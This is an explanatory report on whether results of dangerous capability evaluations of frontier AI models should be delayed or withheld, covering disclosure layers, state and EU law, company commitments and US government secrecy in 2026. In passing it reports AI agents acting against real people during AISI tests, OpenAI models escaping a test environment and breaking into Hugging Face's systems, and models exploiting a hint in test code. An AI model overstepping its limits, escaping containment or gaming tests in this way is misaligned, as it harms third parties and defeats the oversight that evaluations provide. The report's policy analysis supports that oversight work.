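# Should the results of dangerous capability evaluations be delayed or embargoed?

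## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what would it mean to delay their results?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, even if no one has ever used the model that way. Evaluators run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some evaluators work for the companies that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others work for security firms, nonprofits or government institutes, and often get access to the models before the public does.

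The results help a developer decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Outside the company, both a hospital's security staff and a criminal would want to know that a model can now break into networks like the hospital's. Whoever holds the result therefore has to choose whether to publish it at once, in stages, after a fixed delay, or not at all.

### What the tests measure

An impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, reserves the word for a capability that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. That depends heavily on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person with no centrifuges, and rather more for a state that already employs nuclear engineers. So the evaluator ought to specify the actor, what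 that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model would remove. (Alignment evaluations are a separate matter. There the tester checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous in a criminal's hands.)

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in roughly three ways, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The least demanding is to compare the new model with one the company already considers safe. If the new model does worse on biology benchmarks, for example, the company can often stop there. If not, it can test for a bottleneck skill, such as troubleshooting in a laboratory. The most demanding is to simulate a large part of the threat, for instance by having novices work through a mock version of the key steps, some with the model and some without,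 and comparing how often they succeed. Developers usually write down in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards, then use the results to help decide on safeguards and release.

The most recent example for hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a weakly defended company network, which the testers estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first to do so, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By December AISI had a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*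 (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The biology example appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card, or model card, is a model report, the document in which a developer publishes its evaluation results. OpenAI gave the model 322 questions, written by specialists for the nonprofit SecureBio, about problems in virology experiments. Each question came with four to ten statements, and the model earned credit only if it picked every true one and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, about what the top fifth of experts score.

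That is a strong result about knowledge, but it is less clear whether that knowledge would get a novice through the actual lab work. The group Active Site tested this in a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal lab experience over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had frontier models from mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the models gave no statistically significant advantage on the full set of core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, though the results leaned in their favor. Those models are more than a year older than Astra, so the trial can't settle what Astra would add. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" risk in biology as a precaution and acknowledges that further lab studies could change its assessment.

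These numbers all depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. OpenAI reports a second virology score, 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly. Even with good elicitation, a score is closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. AISI gave Mythos Preview a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and performance was still improving when it reached that limit.

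### The four layers of a result

The result of an evaluation can be divided into four layers: the headline finding, the scores, the method, and the raw material, such as transcripts. Each layer can be published without the others.

One of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows all four. The company's security experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. The headline finding, based on this test and several others, is that Astra meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The scores are the times the attacks took. Astra had a working browser attack after 29 hours, but against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack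 to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. OpenAI's description of the method says that Astra ran in the company's standard coding-agent software with web access, debuggers and up to 64 subagents, and that the experts could supervise but could not offer ideas. The raw material is the transcripts, the product names, the configurations and the attacks themselves. OpenAI withheld the names, the detailed configurations and the workings of the attacks, saying that some systems may still lack a patch.

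| Layer | What an attacker learns | What a defender learns | What a voter learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline finding | Such attacks are now feasible, and this model is worth misusing or stealing | Unknown flaws will surface faster, so patching has to speed up | A company has built a model in a risk class that none of its earlier models reached |
| Scores | Roughly how long an attack takes | How little time there may be to respond | How big the jump is, given an older model to compare |
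| Method | A set-up to copy: how many agents, which tools, how long to persist | How to run the same search on one's own code | Little directly, but independent experts can say whether to believe the headline |
| Raw material | A working attack on software in daily use | The exact flaw to fix, for those who maintain the product | Almost nothing |

The top and bottom rows look fairly easy, because a voter gets most of what she needs from the headline and an attacker gets most of what he wants from the raw material. The middle is harder, because a headline or a score without its method can mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI itself suspects that the figure is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it recalled from its training. The outside firm Irregular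 saw Astra solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for the older model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts watched the same model break into a browser and a kernel that they describe as hardened. Both findings can be right, since the targets and set-ups differed, but nobody could work that out from the headlines.

Raw material such as transcripts also helps in checking results, because it can reveal problems that a score alone would not show. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests after reading the transcripts and finding that some interim versions of the model had picked up a hint about the right answer from the name of a variable in the test software.

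Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a good example of publishing by layer. The firm gives its finding, its scores and an outline of its method, but describes three of the flaws (in a database system, a browser engine and a phone's handling of text messages) only in general terms, because they may still be present in systems people use.

### Kinds of delay

A publication delay is any gap between obtaining a result and publishing it, planned or not. It can be very short. OpenAI's staff concluded one night in August 2026 that they could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and they announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI published the Zero Energy result about three months after Astra's release, but the publication delay may have been shorter, because time spent waiting to test doesn't count towards it. AISI's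 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its test agents took unsanctioned action against real people, an incident it reported in August, and could resume most evaluation work only around October 1.

Staged disclosure means releasing different parts of a result, or releasing it to different audiences, at different times. Astra is the clearest case so far. On August 7, the public got a provisional headline finding and very little else. On September 1, OpenAI stated the finding more firmly in *Path to Astra* (2026), added some scores and an outline of the expert-led tests, and promised to release the rest at launch. The full system card followed on September 3.

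An embargo is stricter because chosen recipients already have the result but may not publish it until a set date or event. If OpenAI had sent its August finding to reporters and regulators on condition that they keep quiet until launch day, the public would have waited almost four weeks for something a few hundred people knew.

In coordinated disclosure, some people also hear first, but they are the people who can fix the problem. The public hears after an agreed time or once a fix exists. Computer security has worked this way for years. OpenAI followed the practice with a set of 22 hacking challenges built on real software, nearly all involving previously unreported flaws. It published the score (Astra solved 10 of the 22) but is withholding the names of the affected software during the disclosure process. An embargo, by contrast, can end on a launch date that has nothing to do with repairs.

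Withholding means keeping scores or supporting material from the public with no release date. For example, OpenAI wrote three detailed biological attack scenarios to test its safeguards, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It showed them to a few trusted outsiders but does not publish them because it thinks they may be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information.

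Redaction means cutting passages from a document before publishing it. OpenAI publishes some excerpts from Astra's transcripts in abridged and redacted form, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a heading on the scope of its redactions. A redaction may be temporary, as part of a coordinated disclosure, or permanent, which amounts to withholding. If the publisher marks the cut, readers at least know that something is missing, which they wouldn't know if nobody mentioned the result.

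### Who imposes the delay, and on what

OpenAI chose to withhold the product names and could reverse that decision at any time, whereas an editor in a country that bans pre-election polls cannot legally publish them. A law that bans speech before publication, rather than penalizing it afterwards, is a prior restraint, and it needs a much stronger justification than a company's own decision to wait. Laws can also require developers to publish.

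Delaying a result is also different from delaying a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, while AISI published what the model could do. Anthropic launched a Mythos-level model for general use, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, with safeguards that pass certain risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI followed the same order with Astra in August, when it announced the finding at once and delayed parts of the model's development and release. With Zero Energy, the order was reversed, and customers had been using Astra for months before they could read how it did.

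Governments can delay models as well. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* lists American export controls on Claude Fable and restrictions on GPT-5.6 alongside Anthropic's voluntary wait. The post argues against such delays unless the developer also slows its own development and internal use of the model, because a wide gap between what companies have and what the public has seen leaves society less able to react. Even if one doubts that conclusion, published evaluations are among the few ways for outsiders to learn what a model can do while only the company can use it. Delaying the results during that period therefore does more harm than delaying them after release.

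Staged access also differs from delaying results, because it limits who may use a model, while everyone could still read the same results on the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work, which must apply for access.

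### Why compare this with opinion polls?

The argument for delaying capability results resembles the one for poll blackouts, which are legal bans on publishing opinion polls for a set time before or during an election. Lawmakers keep even accurate polls from the public because of what people may do after reading them, such as voting for a candidate because that candidate is expected to win (the bandwagon effect). People who want to hold back capability results are also worried about how readers will use accurate information. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a capability result could help someone break into a database, while a poll could not. But courts have ruled on blackout laws, foreign outlets have broken them, and researchers have measured how polls affect voters, whereas there is hardly any such evidence about delaying AI results.

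## Who decides today what developers publish, and when?

Developers mostly decide for themselves. Neither California nor the European Union bans publishing AI results for a set period, and their laws encourage publication. But the duty to publish usually starts when a company releases a model, which can be months after it got the result, and the company still chooses the tests and writes the summary. Beyond the law, publication depends on the companies' own promises and on any terms an outside evaluator negotiates into its contract.

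### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

A developer that deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must post a transparency report on its website by the day of deployment. A smaller developer's report covers little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card.

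"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. On a literal reading, a model that makes a human hacker far more productive might not count, as long as the human stays in charge. Much of what cyber evaluations measure is relevant to that kind of help, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to publish those results.

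SB 53 lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. These rules seem sensible, but they only cover text that was in the document to begin with. Because the law calls for summaries, a company can often leave out a score, a method or a transcript without a redaction to show readers that something is missing. The main check on this is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

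Before release, the public has no right to any results. "Deploying" a model means making it available to third parties for use, so a company can use a model internally for months, or give evaluators access to it, without publishing anything. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to announce its August finding about Astra before launch day.

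SB 53's duty to publish results also ends at release, unless the developer later deploys a substantially modified version. If a tester finds six weeks after launch that better elicitation doubles the model's score, the law doesn't require a new public report. But a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

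### New York, and the push for a federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she agreed on changes with the legislature and signed those on March 27, 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the changes align the act with California's law. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to another firm, Davis Polk, and the largest developers will again have the most duties.

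A company that already complies in California should therefore have little new to write and can probably expect similar grounds for redaction. Incident reports will be due much sooner, though. The deadline announced at the December signing was 72 hours, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department might use to specify what a summary of results must contain. SB 53 leaves that to the developer.

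The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology.

The federal government could still override all three states' laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so Congress is the bigger threat to these laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year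 preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, senators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of that month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

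The November midterm elections probably haven't settled the matter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive them but thinks a federal standard could follow. For the publication of results, the most important provision in any such bill would be its own reporting duty. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, American readers would again rely on what companies volunteer and what European rules happen to make public.

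### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reproduces many of the Code's measures in its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

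In Europe, a company that has signed the Code reports to the regulator first. It gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if it is acting in good faith and hands over an interim report. It must update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The company also gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework is the policy that sets out which capabilities the company tests for and how it will respond to them.

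The public gets only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and signatories have to publish these only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. METR's extract gives no deadline for the summaries, and a company could argue that publication isn't necessary in its case. The Code therefore assures the public of less information than SB 53 does, although it gives the European regulator a good deal more than California's regulator receives. The six-month updates should also include some results that arrive after release.

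This is already staged disclosure by audience, with no date set for the public to see the full report.

### What the companies promise

A company's safety framework used to be voluntary, but SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish one and comply with it. The company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because the company must comply with what it writes, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments that are hard to violate.

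Many of the promises are vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. These scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse.

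Anthropic, which scored highest, promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and to notify the US government if a model needs more than its standard protections. OpenAI, which scored 64%, was unusually specific about what it would publish. It promised to disclose the scope of testing, the evaluations for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. But this covers only "major deployments", and OpenAI may redact or summarize to protect safety or intellectual property. Microsoft, which also scored 64%, promised to publish relevant evaluations and the model's risk rating while taking care over information hazards. Amazon promised information about its safety evaluations "in connection with the launch" of a frontier model, which at least ties the promise to a date.

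Google DeepMind was the clearest example of a company that promised to tell only governments. It "aims" to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish evaluation results and gave the company a score of 43%. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it gives its industry partners. The coding company Magic promised its own board a quarterly report on its models' scores.

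Companies sometimes go further than their promises. Google publishes model cards even though its framework didn't commit it to publishing results. Stelling and colleagues also marked OpenAI down for not promising to alert anyone if a model reached its "Critical" threshold, yet the company told the public about Astra anyway. But this goodwill can change. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it wrote in its framework only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of what it publishes.

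### Release dates and report dates

In 2025, several reports came out weeks after the model.

| Model | Developer | Released | Report published | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | No system card | n/a |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
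| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 29, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

The biggest argument was over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google described the March release as "experimental" and said a model card could wait until the model was more widely available. The card it later published was short, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments that it and other companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline, so both sides could claim to be right. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, saying it did not consider the model a frontier model.

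Google would have a harder time making that argument today, because SB 53 has no general exception for experimental releases. It does exclude giving a model to a third party for the *primary purpose* of developing or evaluating it, but it would be a stretch to describe millions of ordinary users that way. OpenAI's argument might still work, depending on how much computing power went into the model.

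All the late reports in the table date from before SB 53 took effect, but six models are too few to show that the law is why Astra's report was on time, particularly since Anthropic was already publishing on release day in 2025.

A report published on time can still include only limited testing by outsiders. Apollo Research, an evaluation firm, and Britain's AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before its release, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators with so little time can't easily design new tests, or debug and rerun the ones that fail, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. If a developer has to publish on release day and won't delay the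 release, the obvious way to improve the report is to give evaluators access earlier.

### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator that works with a company before release usually depends on that company for access, and their contract determines what the evaluator may publish. Stelling and colleagues checked 12 companies' frameworks for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 scored 0%. SB 53 doesn't help much either, since it requires the developer to report how far outsiders were involved but not what they concluded. Illinois will require an independent audit every year, but the audit will check compliance with the law, not test what a model can do.

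*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses the options most fully. It covers assessments in which outsiders work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. These assessments mostly examine how well the company controls its own AI agents, rather than dangerous capabilities, but the same publication terms could be used for either.

At one extreme, the public never learns that the review happened. This is the easiest arrangement for a wary company to accept, and it can still lead to fixes. When METR tried out such a review at Anthropic in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one hole in its monitoring in under 24 hours. But nobody outside can tell whether a company ignored the findings. The evaluator might instead publish only who reviewed whom, when and for what purpose. That could be worse than publishing nothing if readers assume the review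 found no problems.

A summary report gives the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limits of their work and their recommendations. A detailed report adds the methods and evidence so that other experts can check the reasoning, but it takes longer to clear for publication and contains more information that might help an attacker.

With either kind of report, the contract may include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. The public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues discuss this option but do not report that any company has such a clause in force. The argument for it is that some companies might otherwise refuse to let evaluators in, and a private review is better than none. But companies would presumably use the clause to block bad reports, so the published ones would give too favorable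 a picture. People would know that a report had been blocked and would draw their own conclusions, but they couldn't tell whether the findings were embarrassing or truly dangerous.

A broad right to redact can come close to a veto. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the contract, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work. This would have allowed OpenAI to remove most of the report's substance, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The report describes the methods, the evidence, the limits on access and how much the redactions matter.

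METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies provided nonpublic information, and METR did not need their approval to publish the text. But METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since committed his company to hosting outside reviewers on an ongoing basis. Under his proposal, the company could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it is unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover many unfavorable findings, so the effect of this rule depends heavily on who decides what qualifies. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators and have them publish detailed reports at least every quarter,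 stating whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. That last requirement places very little burden on a developer.

They would also let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body in a largely unredacted report. They concede that this will be hard to achieve while companies take part voluntarily. Under this arrangement, officials might learn of a grave problem well before the public did, and would have to decide for themselves whether to publish it.

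## What has the US government withheld about its model testing in 2026?

Since June 2026, the US government has withheld both the results of its tests on frontier models and the rules for those tests. The withholding of the rules is much better documented, because officials have acknowledged in writing that they have a seven-page framework and won't release it. A newspaper reported the order to stop publishing test results, citing unnamed sources.

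### What CAISI used to publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main AI testing unit. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since then. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

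CAISI made some of its work public. For example, NIST lists a pre-deployment test that CAISI ran jointly with its British counterpart. CAISI also published research that found significant security vulnerabilities in the openly available models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised that research for helping developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

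The DeepSeek research was probably easy to publish. Anyone can download an open model, so CAISI presumably didn't need early access or have to promise confidentiality. An American company that lets the government test an unreleased model has more reason to ask for confidentiality.

### The reported order to stop

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on June 9, in Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Citing unnamed sources, the Journal said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Budd (2026) cites the article in the letter, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*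 summarizes it.

The Journal linked the directive to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also reported a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials thinking the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Either could explain the pause. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

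The evidence that publication stopped is firmer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8 carried by ABC News, states it as fact and adds that Congress began asking about it in August. (CAISI is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) But the halt doesn't prove that there was an order. The unit has $10 million a year and no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. A unit in that state might publish less without anyone telling it to.

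Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the unit's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry the White House could soften the unit's findings, although the story gives no example. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

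One is a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order contains no provision on publishing them.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The company and the government would choose those partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which could come earlier than the public release that press accounts usually cite. The order also says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of models.

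The order does not require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process covers only hacking ability, so the order gives no reason to withhold a biology result or an evaluation of a Chinese model's security flaws. If the Journal's account is right, the pause covered considerably more than the order did.

The order doesn't stop companies from publishing their own results. Such a ban would be legally different from the government keeping quiet about its own tests. OpenAI published Astra's full system card in September, after the framework was complete. But the order calls for "nondisclosure requirements" when the government gets access to a model. These seem meant to protect the company's secrets, but outsiders can't check whether the framework also limits what a company may say about the government's findings.

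### The unpublished framework

On August 3, an unnamed White House official said the framework had been finished on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order hadn't marked the framework as classified, and many observers expected to read it. The official responded that the White House won't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

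The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials reportedly encouraged companies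 to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which would make the test results more relevant to the public, although the public cannot see them.

A later article, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), adds that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, before their release. The same article says that even the companies in the room were essentially relying on memory for what the framework contained. Companies that weren't invited know even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry feared these companies would stay out of a voluntary review they couldn't read about.

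Semafor also reported that officials had told companies to expect a public event about the framework later in August. None of this coverage gives a more specific release date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown about it.

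### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7, it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The cyber director's office replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a motion by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on September 1.

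Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the program. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Even if Protect Democracy won on every point, the public would learn who can see the results and on what terms, but not how any model had performed.

The first records arrived within two weeks. Nearly all of the 132 pages were redacted, and they revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of documents.

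On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report by a small news site that links to the government's letter. An index sent with the letter describes each record, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. That agreement may not have required the government to release any records, though. Protect Democracy's lead counsel had said she expected a deal on a production schedule, which can set a deadline for an agency's response without requiring disclosure.

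The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal material such as drafts and legal advice. It is hard to see how Exemption 1 applies, because in August the White House official seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official was speaking loosely, or perhaps only a few passages are classified. In the second case, one would expect the government to release the rest, but its letter says that no part can reasonably be separated out.

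### Delay, embargo or withholding?

| Material | Kind of secrecy | Release date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's reports on models | First a pause, now withholding | None | AP for the halt itself; unnamed sources for the order behind it |
| Cyber benchmarks, threshold and assessments | Withholding, with some sharing among developers and researchers | None | Text of the executive order |
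| The voluntary framework | Withholding, after a briefing for selected companies | None, apart from talk of an August event | The government's October letter; unnamed sources for the contents |
| Documents on trusted partners and legal authority | Withholding | None | The same letter |

None of these is currently an embargo, because none has a set end date. CAISI's pause came closest. If it was meant to last only while the administration carried out the order, it was due to end around August 1, the deadline for both the framework and the classified process. The AP found that the unit was still not publishing three months later.

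### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The government has given very little explanation on the record. For the framework, it has offered the official's remark in August and the three exemptions, and the White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. For CAISI's reports, the Journal described the worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the government hasn't stated it publicly.

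Publishing the benchmarks could let a developer tune a model to score just below the exact threshold, and could show a hostile government what the testers don't look for. These risks are much smaller for a document about who may apply, how long a review lasts and how the government protects a company's secrets. Protect Democracy made roughly the same distinction when it left the benchmarks out of its request.

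The group mainly argues that accountability suffers when Congress can't see the terms of a program it is supposed to oversee and a company shut out of early access can't find out why. It cites events in June, when the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The government then let a few "trusted partners" regain access to Mythos 5 first, without naming them or saying how it chose them.

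Its complaint is also about safety. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. Researchers working on that kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it, so they may duplicate its work or miss a gap they assume it covers. This seems the stronger point for anyone who cares mainly about preventing harm, since it doesn't depend on suspecting officials of favoritism.

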